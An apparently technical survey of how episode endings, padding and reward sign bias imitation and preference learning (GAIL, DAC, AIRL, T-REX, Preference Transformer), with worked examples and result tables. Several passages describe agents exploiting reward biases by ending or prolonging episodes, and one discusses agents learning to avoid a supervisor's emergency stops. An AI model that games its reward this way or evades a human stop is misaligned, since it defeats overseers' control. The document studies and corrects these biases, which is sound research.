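Assigning zero reward after an episode ends is equivalent to padding the episode with an absorbing state whose reward is fixed at 0. Discriminator-Actor-Critic (DAC) learns that reward instead. It adds a number to each state's description that is 1 in the absorbing state and 0 elsewhere, and sets all the other numbers to zero in the absorbing state. DAC then trains its classifier on absorbing states from both the expert's data and the agent's, and the classifier scores them like any other step.

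If the expert's episodes end and the agent's don't, the absorbing state looks typical of the expert and earns a high reward. If only the agent's episodes end, it earns a low one. The return from the last real step becomes

r(last step) + γ × r(absorbing) / (1 − γ)

With a discount of 0.99, the second term is 99 times the reward of a single padded step. Kostrikov and colleagues found this closed formula much less stable in practice than letting the value estimate build up step by step.

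Suppose that in the three-state example the absorbing state has D = 0.5, since both routes end there. The padding then adds 67.9 to the expert's return and 66.6 to the loop's, because the loop arrives two steps later. The direct route now has the higher total, 69.7 against 69.0. Any padded reward above about 0.34 per step would put the direct route ahead.

Kostrikov and colleagues showed that an agent can learn from the sign of the reward alone on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends when it falls. They left the classifier untrained, with D fixed at 0.5, so every step earned the same positive reward. The agent saw no demonstrations, yet it reached a score of around 1,000, about a third of the expert's, and beat behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to predict the expert's actions directly.

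They also tested a simulated Kuka robot arm that had to touch a block, or push one block next to another, in as few frames as possible. People supplied 600 demonstrations through a virtual reality headset. The agent trained with the reward −log(1 − D) and no special handling of absorbing states failed completely, whereas DAC quickly learned both tasks.

In a much larger study, *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) separated the effect of padding from other design choices by training more than 500,000 agents on ten control tasks while varying over 50 settings. In five of the tasks, episodes can end early and longer ones tend to be better. On these five, −log(1 − D) did much better than the other formulas without the absorbing state, but no better with it, which suggests that much of that advantage came from survival bias. They call the absorbing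 state "crucial" when episodes vary in length.

### Whether a reward of either sign is enough

A simpler remedy would be to use AIRL's formula and leave the padding at zero. Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, argue that this is enough. In their example, a perfect classifier gives a reward R for the expert's action and 0 for any other. One step from the goal, the agent can finish and collect R, or alternate forever between a wrong action and a right one. Alternating earns γR + γ³R + …, or γR/(1 − γ²), which is more than R whenever the discount factor γ is above 0.618. If a wrong action earns −R instead of 0, alternating earns −R/(1 + γ), and finishing is always better. With this penalty, the agent also doesn't gain by ending the episode with a wrong action.

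They tested the formulas on five grid-world tasks. In Empty and DoorKey, the episode ends only when the agent reaches the goal or runs out of time. In the other three tasks, a mistake also ends the episode: opening a door of the wrong colour, opening the blue door before the red one, or touching lava. The table shows the share of 60 test runs that succeeded with each formula.

| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift (lava) |
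|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Constant +0.693, no demonstrations | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| log D | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Constant −0.693, no demonstrations | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.65 |
| DAC | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| log D − log(1 − D) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

AIRL's formula did best, though its lead over log D is small given only three training runs per method. DAC may have done poorly because all endings lead to the same absorbing state, so the padding after opening the wrong door is worth as much as the padding after opening the right one. In the three-state calculation, padding supplied 67.9 of the expert's 69.7 points, so the steps that distinguish a good ending from a bad one could add little. A separate absorbing state for each kind of ending would let the classifier tell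 them apart, provided the environment reports how the episode ended. Jena and colleagues also tested their own PPO-based version of DAC rather than the original.

The results reverse on walking robots. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (Wang, 2021) compared eight formulas using GAIL with PPO and five expert trajectories. A score of 1 is roughly expert performance. AIRL's formula scored 1.105 on HalfCheetah and 0.912 on Reacher, where episodes have a fixed length. It scored between −0.004 and 0.014 on Ant, Hopper and Walker2d, where a fall or another bad posture ends the episode. The always-positive −log(1 − D) scored above 0.9 on all six tasks.

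Jena and colleagues' argument assumes that the classifier already rewards the agent for taking the expert's actions. At the start of training on a walking task, the agent rarely takes such actions, so nearly all its rewards are negative and falling over is the quickest way to stop them. Rewards that can take either sign are therefore not enough if the agent learns to end episodes early before it earns a positive reward. Orsini and colleagues found that AIRL's formula did best on all tasks with computer-generated demonstrations once they had added the learned absorbing state, so the two remedies may work better together than separately.

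Positive step rewards did not always produce good results in Wang's experiments either. Training with the plain output D, which lies between 0 and 1, gave scores above 1 on Ant, Hopper and Walker2d. Training with the exponential e^D, which lies between 1 and 2.718, gave −0.008, 0.562 and 0.243 respectively. Wang suspects that giving every step at least 1 point, however poor the step, disrupts early learning. This minimum acts much like a positive constant added to each step reward.

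### A pair of tests that differ only in sign

A biased algorithm can look good on a single test if its bias suits the task, so Freire and colleagues adapted the three-state example into two tasks. In both, the agent can move between two states until a limit of ten steps, or move to a third state that ends the episode. Every step earns +1 in EarlyTerm+ and −1 in EarlyTerm−, so the best policy keeps going in the first and ends the episode in the second. An algorithm with a fixed preference for long or short episodes passes only one of them.

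They ran each algorithm with 15 random seeds. Three published implementations of GAIL gave opposite results:

| Implementation | EarlyTerm+ | EarlyTerm− |
|---|---|---|
| GAIL from the `imitation` library | Matches the expert | Worse than random |
| GAIL from Stable Baselines | Matches the expert | Worse than random |
| GAIL from Justin Fu's code | Worse than random | Matches the expert |
| Preference learning | Random to expert, depending on the seed | Random to expert, depending on the seed |

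Two research groups could test GAIL on a task where episodes can end early and reach opposite conclusions because they downloaded different code.

The preference-based method of Christiano and colleagues fails because the implementation compared only segments of equal length. These comparisons don't determine the constant c, and here that leaves the sign of the reward undetermined too. The reward network keeps whatever sign its random initial weights gave it, so whether the agent succeeds depends on luck.

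### Removing early endings

Christiano and colleagues had already removed variable-length episodes from their experiments, though their stated concern was leaked information. If an episode ends when a robot falls over, the agent can learn something about the task from that ending even if it never sees a reward. They wanted the agent to learn the task only from human feedback.

In the robot tasks, they replaced the end of the episode with a penalty for leaving the permitted range of positions, which the agent had to learn from the comparisons. In Atari, they hid lost lives and game endings from the agent, so play became one continuous episode. When a program supplied the comparisons, they replaced the end of a game with a penalty in every game except Pong. They instead gave human annotators a written rule that a clip showing the agent dying is bad, but a clip that begins after its death counts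 as average play. Because the method rescales rewards to a mean of zero, this rule is roughly equivalent to padding with zeros.

The imitation library defaults to fixed-length episodes for the same reason. Its documentation argues that CartPole and MountainCar, two standard test tasks, require learning only one bit, the sign of the reward. CartPole ends when a pole falls, so any constant positive reward favours keeping it upright. MountainCar ends when a car reaches the top of a hill, so any constant negative reward favours getting there quickly. An algorithm that solves either task may therefore have learned only the sign of the reward from its demonstrations.

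The argument correctly identifies which policy is optimal, but an agent must still find that policy. Jena and colleagues found that agents given a constant negative reward solved Empty in every run, but solved DoorKey, which requires fetching a key first, in only a quarter of runs. In *Reward Leakage in Imitation Learning*, Dsouza (2022) removed the expert's data from GAIL's training loss, so the classifier gave every image the same negative reward. Agents trained this way learned several maze and 3D navigation tasks from images, while agents trained with the demonstrations failed. Trying to match the expert may have interfered with the simpler signal from episode endings. The agent without demonstrations did not learn a task with lava, where the quickest way to end the episode is a bad one.

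DAC's padding corrects the bias, but episode endings still leak information. The library's documentation points out that the padding lets every algorithm exploit this information equally well. Only a fixed episode length prevents algorithms from using it.

Fixing the length has drawbacks because many real tasks end. A robot that has put the cup on the shelf is finished, but a fixed-length version of the task must specify what it should do for the remaining steps. Dsouza notes that some conversions leave the set of actions unchanged, so the best action after success is unclear. Training can also slow down because more of the data comes from steps where the outcome is already settled.

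Demonstrations can also conflict with a fixed episode length. In two of the tasks that Orsini and colleagues used, opening a door and hammering a nail, the human demonstrators stopped when they considered the job done, but the agent always had to act for exactly 200 steps. The agent may therefore have been unable to match the human data exactly.

Knox and colleagues advise researchers who force episodes to a fixed length to explain how this changes the set of optimal policies. Fixed length is well justified for comparing algorithms, because otherwise an algorithm can seem to have learned the task when the sign of its rewards merely happened to favour the right episode length. It is harder to defend for a system whose job has a natural end. The library allows variable length when the ending condition is simple and the behaviour is complex, such as a robot hand that solves a Rubik's cube and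 stops if the robot falls, as long as researchers disclose it.

### Endings in recent work

Some recent methods still let episodes end and choose the sign of the reward to suit. *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (Scherer, Watson and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes a large robot-control model with a reward learned from demonstrations. This reward is normally positive for the expert's actions, negative for wrong actions in familiar situations and near zero in unfamiliar ones. Because success ends the episode, positive rewards would encourage the robot to delay finishing. The paper describes a correction that caps the reward and subtracts its maximum, which makes the reward negative at every step.

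This correction replaces survival bias with termination bias, which is reasonable if success is the only way to end an episode early. If a robot could also end the episode by dropping its tool, the correction might encourage it to do so. The method raised success on a needle-threading task from 14 to 92 per cent, but that comparison tests the whole method, not the correction alone.

Ending an episode early can distort training even when the ending itself carries no reward. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, study agents that a supervisor can halt with an emergency stop. In a simulated moon-landing task, they set the added reward to zero, so fine-tuning should have left the original policy unchanged. But treating each stop as the end of the episode cut off all later reward, including the reward for staying close to the original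 policy. The agent learned to avoid stops above all else, and its success rate collapsed.

They fix this by treating the stop as truncation. The recording ends, but the training target still includes the estimated value of the next state, so the only loss from a stop is the penalty the designers chose. Truncation cannot replace the experience that a stop prevents. When false alarms occurred in 99 per cent of training runs, their method's success rate fell from 0.99 to 0.61.

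Other terms in the training objective can also reward living or dying. Many algorithms add a bonus for varied actions, measured against a policy that chooses uniformly at random. Using this reference subtracts the same amount at each step, which changes the total only by a constant when the number of steps is fixed. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that with absorbing states this amount accumulates only while the agent survives, so it becomes a penalty for staying alive. With four possible actions, the penalty is log 4, or about 1.39, per step, multiplied by the weight on the bonus. Without it, the bonus is never negative for a finite set of actions, so it favours survival.

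Rewards learned from preferences also have this problem. In the delivery game that Knox and colleagues used, *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports that a poorly learned reward can produce a policy that never ends the game, for a true return of minus infinity. The paper applies a discount of 0.999 when computing policies and their returns, so a steady loss of 1 point per step totals at most 1,000. This keeps the evaluation finite but does not correct the learned reward.

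Dividing by the length of the surviving trajectory creates the opposite error. *Arrive and Survive* (2026) examines agents that learn which goals they can reach by sampling later states from their recorded trajectories. If the agent crashes, only the states before the crash are valid samples, and the usual method rescales their weights to add up to 1. This scales up shorter trajectories more, so the method overestimates how well an agent that is about to crash reaches its goals. If the weights shrink by 1 per cent per step, rescaling multiplies them by about 10.5 when the crash is ten steps away and by about 1.6 when it is a hundred steps away.

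## Cutting, padding and encoding a fixed pool of trajectories

Changing how episodes end requires control over the environment. In a finished pool of recordings, the lengths are already set, so a designer who wants equal lengths must cut the long recordings, pad the short ones, or convert each recording into a fixed number of inputs. All three methods affect what the reward model can learn about length.

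### Snippets that inherit a label

T-REX trains on short snippets cut from ranked trajectories. Nine trajectories give only 36 pairs, which is very little data for a neural network, so Brown and colleagues drew many snippets from each pair. Each snippet keeps the rank of its trajectory, even if that stretch of behaviour was unusually good or bad. Training compares the summed rewards of two snippets of equal length.

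For three simulated robots (HalfCheetah, Hopper and Ant), each trajectory had 1,000 steps, and training used 5,000 random pairs of 50-step snippets. Two such trajectories contain about 904,000 possible pairs. For Atari, training used 6,000 pairs of snippets, each 50 to 100 observations long, with the restriction on starting points described earlier.

Cutting trajectories into snippets of equal length removes any link between length and preference, but many of the labels that snippets inherit from their full trajectories are wrong. Suppose the better trajectory earns 0.1 more per step on average, and each step's reward varies independently with a standard deviation of 1. The better trajectory's snippet then has the higher true sum in 69 per cent of comparisons at 50 steps, 94 per cent at 500 steps and 99 per cent at 1,000.

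Brown and colleagues shuffled the ranking of whole Hopper trajectories and found that T-REX tolerated up to about 15 per cent of pairs in the wrong order. This test doesn't measure the errors caused by cutting trajectories, because those errors were present at every level of shuffling.

Snippets work best when reward accrues evenly, as it does for a robot that should run forwards. With the weakest set of HalfCheetah demonstrations, T-REX produced a policy that travelled 46.9 units, against 12.5 for the best demonstration. In Enduro, a policy trained from short snippets scored no points. Brown and colleagues switched to 2,000 pairs of whole games, removed up to five frames from the start and kept only one frame in every three to six. The resulting policy scored 586.8, against 84 for the best demonstration. Dropping frames shortens a game but keeps the order of events and, roughly, the ending.

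*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019) introduced D-REX, which generates the ranking automatically. It trains a policy to copy the demonstrations, replaces a growing share of the policy's actions with random ones, and ranks the resulting trajectories from least to most noisy. Like T-REX, D-REX then compares snippets of equal length, though the length can differ from pair to pair. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) objects that added noise may not steadily worsen behaviour in more complex tasks. Where it doesn't, the ranking label is wrong even before the trajectories are cut into snippets.

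### What a snippet leaves out

A robot might make two attempts to deliver a cup. In the successful attempt, it takes 99 careful steps worth 0.1 each, then delivers the cup in a final step worth 20, for a total of 29.9. In the failed attempt, it takes 39 fast steps worth 0.2 each, then drops the cup in a final step worth −10, for a total of −2.2.

Cutting both attempts into every possible ten-step snippet gives 91 snippets from the successful attempt, only one of which includes the delivery, and 31 from the failed attempt, only one of which includes the drop. Of the 2,821 possible pairs, 2,700 contain neither event. In these pairs, the failed attempt's snippet has the higher true sum (2 against 1), but the inherited label ranks it lower. The label matches the order of the true sums in only 4 per cent of all pairs.

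These inherited labels can still be useful, because fast carrying may have caused the drop and the model can learn from them to avoid it. But the model then learns something closer to what each step leads to than to the value of the step itself, and it will penalise fast carrying even when the robot can do it safely.

Equal-length snippets also leave the constant c undetermined. If every step reward were 0.6 lower, the full delivery would total −30.1 and the full drop −26.2, so dropping the cup would score higher than delivering it.

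Having a person label each clip directly avoids inherited errors, but a clip can still end too soon. Knox and colleagues describe one clip in which a car speeds towards a brick wall, ending just before the crash, and another in which a car escapes a crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher sum of rewards because it leaves out the crash, though most viewers would prefer the second. A model that sums per-step rewards can fit that preference only by lowering the reward of the steps before the crash.

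Longer clips reduce these problems but don't remove them. Knox and colleagues show how to construct, for any fixed clip length, a task where error-free choices based on summed reward don't reveal the best policy. Suppose an agent can end an episode immediately for −10 or take a two-step detour to a harmless ending. The detour is better if each step is worth −4, for a total of −8, but worse if each step is worth −6, for a total of −12. One-step clips produce the same choices in both cases, because −4 and −6 are both greater than −10.

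With clips of L steps and a detour of L + 1, the same ambiguity arises when a detour step is worth between −10/L and −10/(L + 1). That range is −10 to −5 for one-step clips, but only −0.5 to −0.476 for twenty-step clips. If the detour takes 100 steps, the range for twenty-step clips widens to between −0.5 and −0.1. The ambiguity therefore depends on the length of the clip relative to the time over which consequences unfold.

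Some inconsistency in people's choices would help here. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people would prefer a −4 step to the −10 ending 99.8 per cent of the time, and a −6 step 98.2 per cent of the time. A large enough dataset could show this difference. But no number of comparisons between one-step clips would provide information about the discount factor γ, because γ has no effect on a single reward.

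### Scaling a target by its share of the length

Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020), in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, fit numerical targets instead of rankings. They object that a ranking discards how far apart the trajectories are. If D-REX ranks three trajectories with 0, 1 and 100 per cent noise, its loss is lowest when the middle score is halfway between the other two, as it would be with 0, 50 and 100 per cent noise.

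Their method first learns a rough reward using AIRL, the adversarial method discussed above, and uses it to score trajectories with different amounts of noise. It then fits an S-shaped curve, σ(η), which gives the expected return at noise level η. Finally, it trains a new reward model so that its step rewards add up to the value on the curve. For a snippet of ℓ steps from a trajectory of T steps, the target is

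(ℓ / T) × σ(η)

Chen and colleagues used snippets of 50 to 500 steps. If the curve gives a 1,000-step trajectory a return of 800, a 50-step snippet has a target of 40 and a 500-step snippet has a target of 400.

These targets do determine c. Adding c to every step reward changes a snippet's prediction by cℓ while its target stays the same, so the loss changes. However, the zero point comes from the rough AIRL reward, so any error in that reward's level carries over to the learned reward.

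Every snippet from one trajectory has the same target per step, so this is a regression on the mean that weights longer snippets more heavily. For the same error per step, a 500-step snippet contributes 100 times as much squared error as a 50-step snippet.

The scaling also assumes that reward accrues evenly. Trajectory A from the first worked example has nine steps worth 0.5 and a success worth 5, so each five-step snippet has a target of 4.75. A snippet's true sum is 7 if it includes the success and 2.5 if it doesn't. A model fitted only to this trajectory could match every target by giving all ten steps 0.95. To learn that the success matters, it needs other trajectories that contain ordinary steps but no success.

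Chen and colleagues compared the method with D-REX on identical pools of noisy trajectories. The table shows the correlation between learned and true returns for two ways of generating the pool. One adds noise during AIRL training, and the other copies the demonstrations, as D-REX originally did.

| Robot | Noisy AIRL pool: regression | Noisy AIRL pool: D-REX | Copied-policy pool: regression | Copied-policy pool: D-REX |
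|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.941 | 0.860 | 0.883 | 0.845 |
| Hopper | 0.940 | 0.880 | −0.050 | −0.023 |
| Ant | 0.970 | 0.199 | 0.649 | 0.621 |

Regression did better in five of the six comparisons, but the experiment changed both the loss and the snippet targets, so it can't show how much the length scaling contributed. On Hopper, the choice of trajectory pool affected results far more than the choice of method.

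Before running these tests, Chen and colleagues switched off the rule that ends a Hopper or Ant episode when the robot is in an unhealthy state. They explain that with early endings, true return would be almost a linear function of length, so a constant reward of +1 per step would correlate with it almost perfectly. Anyone who evaluates a reward model on recordings of different lengths risks the same problem, and can check for it by reporting how well length alone ranks the pool.

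### Fixing the number of steps and charging for the missing ones

In *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing*, Shah, Agadakos and colleagues (2025) train a policy to beat the demonstrations by a margin on each of several costs, such as a lander's distance from its pad, rather than learning a single reward. The costs are never negative and add up over the steps, which creates a termination bias.

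In the snippet version of the method, the policy starts from a state in a demonstration and runs for a fixed number of steps, between 10 and 25 per cent of the maximum length. The method takes the same number of steps from the demonstration, so neither recording has an advantage from being shorter. It then divides both recordings into equal pieces and compares the pieces.

Whole trajectories still did better in some tests. On Hopper, the whole-trajectory version had an average true return of 1,470, against 1,070 for the version with fixed snippets. On a lunar landing game with human demonstrations, the whole-trajectory version scored 193 and the snippet version scored 6. The snippet version did slightly better on a two-legged walker, at 1,861 against 1,688, but the difference was well within the spread of results. The gap in lunar landing may exist because a landing depends heavily on its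 last moments, though Shah and colleagues did not test this.

For whole trajectories, they sometimes pad instead. In their example, every state has a cost of 10 except a successful ending, which has a cost of 0. A demonstration succeeds after four states and totals 40. One policy succeeds after six and totals 60, while another fails in its third state and totals 30, so the failure scores best. To prevent this, they choose a standard length and add a fixed padding cost for each missing step.

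The ranking depends on the size of this penalty, p per missing step. The failure is four states shorter than the slow success, so it ranks last only if p is above 7.5. The quick demonstration is two states shorter than the slow success, so it ranks below the slow one if p is above 10. Only a penalty between 7.5 and 10 gives the right order, whatever the standard length. The designer has to find that range because the penalty is fixed, unlike the learned absorbing-state reward of Discriminator-Actor-Critic. In this example the mean would need no padding, since the three trajectories average 8, 8.6 and 10 per state.

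### Summed features or every step in a row

A reward model can also take a whole trajectory as input and output one score. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, compare two such encodings. Their main proposal, EARS, learns a reward from comparisons of imagined trajectories described by features that a language model designed. As baselines, they trained two models on comparisons of real trajectories from three simulated tasks: setting pandemic restrictions, giving insulin to a diabetic patient, and controlling self-driving cars on a highway.

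According to the paper's appendix, both baselines use the same pool of recordings, the same labels from the true reward, and the same design of network, with two hidden layers of 64 units. They differ in how they present a trajectory to the network:

- The summed model adds up each feature over all steps and rescales every total using a minimum and maximum computed in advance.
- The concatenated model places the features of step 1, step 2 and so on in one long row, without rescaling.

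The table gives the resulting input sizes, assuming one feature per number in the task's observation. It also gives the number of first-layer weights in the network, which is 64 times the input size.

| Task | Steps | Features per step (also the summed input) | Concatenated input | First-layer weights, summed | First-layer weights, concatenated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | 192 | 312 | 59,904 | 19,968 | 3,833,856 |
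| Insulin | 5,760 | 96 | 552,960 | 6,144 | 35,389,440 |
| Traffic | 300 | 50 | 15,000 | 3,200 | 960,000 |

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compare a model's ranking of 500 trajectories with the true reward's ranking, using a coefficient that is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. Over five runs, EARS needed substantially fewer comparisons than the concatenated model and tended to match or outperform the summed model. Summing therefore seems to have worked better than concatenating, though the paper draws its conclusions about EARS, not about how the other two models compare.

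### What the comparison can establish

The concatenated model would be at a serious disadvantage even if summing were a poor aggregation rule. Each trajectory has at least 15,000 inputs, but the pool has only 450 or 900 trajectories (the appendix gives both figures). With either number, a linear model could generally reproduce any ranking of the training trajectories, including a random one. The concatenated network also has separate weights for every step, so it must learn what a dangerous glucose reading means at step 10 and again at step 5,000.

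Rescaling is another difference. Suppose the inputs are around 100, as blood glucose readings often are, and the initial weights have a common default variance of 1/(3n) for n inputs. Each hidden unit then receives a total with a typical size of about 58. The network applies a tanh function to that total, and tanh is almost flat beyond about 5, so the unit barely responds to training. Inputs between 0 and 1 would give typical totals below 0.6. Poor scaling alone could therefore account for much of the gap. Separating the causes would require rescaling both encodings and then shrinking the concatenated input, for example by averaging over blocks of steps.

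The paper also describes the concatenated model in two incompatible ways. The main text presents it as a model of single steps that can serve directly as a reward function. The appendix gives it every step at once. Writing φ₁ to φ_T for the features of the steps and f for the network, the candidates are:

- Main text: f(φ₁) + f(φ₂) + … + f(φ_T)
- Appendix: f(φ₁, φ₂, …, φ_T)
- Summed model: f(φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_T)

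If the main text is right, the baseline is the ordinary summed-reward model, with a small input and shared weights. The experiment then compares summing before the network with summing after it. But if the appendix is right, the result has little bearing on ordinary RLHF, because standard reward models for control tasks do not work that way.

Summing features over time steps before passing them to the network also loses information. In one version of the insulin task, the true reward includes a curved penalty that rises steeply when glucose is low. Two readings of 100 incur a penalty of about 11, while readings of 40 and 160 incur about 85. Both pairs add up to 200, so a model given only the total glucose could not distinguish them, though other features may reveal the difference.

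The summed model also cannot provide a separate reward for each step, because f is a nonlinear network. If f were linear, the score would split into one term per step, as it does in Bayesian REX and EARS. One could instead reward the agent with the change in the score after each step, since these changes add up to the final score. But each reward would then depend on all the earlier steps, so the agent would have to track the running totals. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use the model only to rank trajectories.

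The choice of features may matter as much as the encoding. When EARS described trajectories in the insulin task by totals of the raw observations instead of totals of the designed features, its ranking agreement fell from 0.74 to 0.44 under one true reward and from 0.71 to 0.07 under the other.

Good ranking agreement does not guarantee good training, as Tien and colleagues found with their robot arm. The test trajectories here came only from policies saved while training on the true reward. If they all have the same length, we also can't learn anything about c from the ranking.

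### Zeros that reveal length

A concatenated network has a fixed number of inputs, but a trajectory may end early because a patient dies or a car crashes. The appendix gives the input size as the number of features times the trajectory's length, which works only if all trajectories are equally long. Otherwise the designer must cut every trajectory to the shortest length or pad the shorter ones.

Cutting all trajectories to the length of the shortest can discard most of the data. If one patient dies at step 500 of 5,760, it removes 91 per cent of each full recording. The simplest alternative is to pad the shorter trajectories with zeros. Zeros add nothing to a summed encoding, though its totals still depend on the trajectory's length. In a concatenated encoding, they show exactly where the episode ended.

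Suppose one feature is always 1. In a linear concatenated model, this feature has a weight w(t) at each step, so a trajectory of T steps receives

w(1) + w(2) + … + w(T)

from it. By choosing these weights, the model can reproduce any function of length, including one that rewards episodes of exactly 200 steps. A constant in an ordinary summed model can add only cT. Real features can serve the same purpose. A living patient's glucose reading is never zero, so a run of zeros at the end is unmistakable.

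Scaling also affects whether zero padding stands out from real steps. Padding looks like a run of average steps if each feature has a mean of zero, or like a run of the lowest possible readings if each feature is scaled from its minimum to its maximum, with the minimum set to zero.

Using length this way would be accurate in the insulin task, because death carries a penalty of 10¹³, while the worst possible glucose readings over a full episode add up to only about 10⁷. A model could correctly rank every death last just by checking for zeros. One of the two traffic rewards is the average speed of all vehicles, which is never negative, so a crash that ends the episode early tends to lower the return as well. In both tasks, a model could score well on the pool without learning which driving or dosing decisions caused the early ending.

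That shortcut would fail if episodes later ended early for a different reason, such as a patient leaving hospital because treatment worked. Running the same network on each real step and ignoring the padded ones would stop the zeros from carrying this signal. The designer would still have to choose between a sum and a mean.

### Comparing when reward arrives

*Offline Preference-Based Trajectory Evaluation* (Diaz, 2026) compares how soon two trajectories reach each level of return, instead of giving each trajectory a single score. The method is proposed for evaluating agents, not for fitting reward models. It assumes that rewards are never negative and rescales the return so that 1 means complete success. For each level R, g(R) is the first step at which the trajectory has reached R, or infinity if it never does.

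Diaz defines three comparisons. Lexicographic return uses the highest level that the two trajectories reach at different times and prefers the trajectory that got there sooner. Return-paired preference makes this comparison at every level and weights each result by the level's width. Interval-paired preference compares how long each trajectory took to get from one level to the next.

The three can disagree. Suppose two agents both succeed, with these times:

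| Return reached | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | step 5 | step 10 |
| 0.8 | step 20 | step 22 |
| 1.0 | step 40 | step 30 |

Lexicographic return ranks Y higher because Y finished first. Return-paired preference favours X by 0.3 + 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.6 because X was ahead for most of the task. Interval-paired preference favours Y by 0.4 because Y was faster over the last two stages. X and Y tie on success rate and final return.

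Such ties are common. Across the agent benchmarks Diaz studied, 75 per cent of comparisons were ties under success rate and 50 per cent under final return, but only 34 to 35 per cent under the new measures. To check whether the extra verdicts were correct, Diaz also tested policies with a known order, made by adding increasing amounts of noise to an optimal policy. The new measures ordered 94 to 96 per cent of pairs correctly, compared with 13 per cent for both success rate and final return, and 92 per cent for success divided by the number of steps. D-REX also assumes that more noise makes a policy worse, but the assumption is safer here because noise can't improve on an optimal policy.

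Steps after the last reward have no effect on any of these measures, so an agent can't gain by idling once it has finished. The measures assume that earning reward sooner is better. Diaz acknowledges that this may be undesirable in some domains, and that partial returns may not reflect real progress.

Lexicographic return and return-paired preference would not correct a wrong zero point in a learned reward. In the Atari experiments on Beam Rider, the idle policy reached a total predicted reward of 102.5 after 99,994 steps, while policy D reached 57.6 after 2,965. If predicted reward built up steadily, lexicographic return would rank the idle policy higher, because only that policy reached the top level. Return-paired preference would score D slightly higher, by 0.56 to 0.44, because D reached the lower levels much sooner. In Seaquest, where the idle policy's lead was far larger, it would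 win over at least 97 per cent of the range of reward levels.

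## Learned weights: attention over steps and sentences

A sum gives every step a weight of 1, and a mean gives every step a weight of 1/T. With learned pooling, a network computes the weights from the whole trajectory, so a decisive moment such as dropping a cup can count for more than the steps around it. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) applied this idea to simulated robots in *Preference Transformer*. They argue that people watching a clip are sensitive to remarkable moments and don't weigh every step equally. They also argue that a step's value can depend on what came before it, which most summed reward models can't capture because their only inputs are the current state and action.

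### How the Preference Transformer scores a segment

The model has two parts. The first is a causal transformer, the kind of network used in language models, which reads the states and actions in order. Its output for step t depends only on steps 1 to t. A linear layer turns that output into the step reward r(t), so the same state can get different rewards after different histories. Kim and colleagues used this to teach a one-legged robot a double backflip, where the reward has to depend on how many rotations the robot has already made.

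The second part is an attention layer. It computes two vectors for each step, a query q(t) and a key k(t), and the product q(i)·k(t) determines how much step i attends to step t. A softmax function then converts the products for each i into positive shares that add up to 1:

a(i,t) = e^(q(i)·k(t)) / [e^(q(i)·k(1)) + … + e^(q(i)·k(T))]

Each step's output is the average of all the step rewards, weighted by these shares, and the score is the plain average of the outputs:

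z(i) = a(i,1) r(1) + … + a(i,T) r(T)

S = [z(1) + … + z(T)] / T

Collecting the terms that contain each reward gives

S = w(1) r(1) + … + w(T) r(T), where w(t) = [a(1,t) + … + a(T,t)] / T

The weights sum to 1 because their total is T sets of shares, each adding up to 1, divided by T. The score is therefore a weighted mean. If every step attends equally to all the others, each weight is 1/T and the score is the plain mean. The attention layer is bidirectional, so a later event can change an early step's weight, but not its reward.

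Kim and colleagues present the ordinary summed model as the special case in which every weight is 1. Their general formula allows this, but their attention layer cannot produce those weights for segments longer than one step, and equal attention weights give a mean instead. The mean and the sum differ only by a constant factor if all segments have the same length, but no single factor converts one to the other when lengths vary.

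### Three steps, then a fourth

Suppose a segment has three steps with rewards of 1, 0 and 4, and the attention layer produces these shares:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Weighted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 1 | 0 | 4 | |
| Attention from step 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.3 |
| Attention from step 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 2.6 |
| Attention from step 3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 3.0 |
| Average weight | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 2.3 |

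The score is 2.3, whether one averages the three outputs or applies the average weights to the rewards. The plain mean is 1.67 and the sum is 5.

A weighted mean always lies between the lowest and highest step rewards, so however many steps follow, this segment cannot score above 4 unless one of them is worth more than 4. By contrast, fifty idle steps worth 0.1 each would double the sum. The constant c also cancels for every pair, as it does under the plain mean.

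Extra steps can still raise the score by changing the weights. For example, a fourth step with a reward of 0 might attend almost entirely to step 3 and receive almost no attention itself. Its output would be close to 4, so the score would rise to about 2.7, even though the plain mean would fall to 1.25.

The model can also learn to reward length directly. Its inputs include each step's position in the segment, so it could give step t a reward of 0.01 × t. With equal attention on every step, a ten-step segment would then score 0.055 and a hundred-step segment 0.505. The model could learn a reward like this if longer segments tended to win in the training comparisons.

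### Policy training without the weights

Each step's weight depends on the whole segment, including later steps, whereas standard reinforcement learning assigns a reward to each step. Kim and colleagues therefore discard the weights after fitting. To label a step in the training data, they feed the model a window of steps ending there and use the last r(t) as the reward. The policy then maximises a discounted sum of these rewards instead of the weighted sum used in fitting, which is the mismatch described in the first section.

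In the example, sixty idle steps worth 0.1 each have a score of 0.1, far below 2.3. Their sum is 6, which is higher than the original segment's 5.

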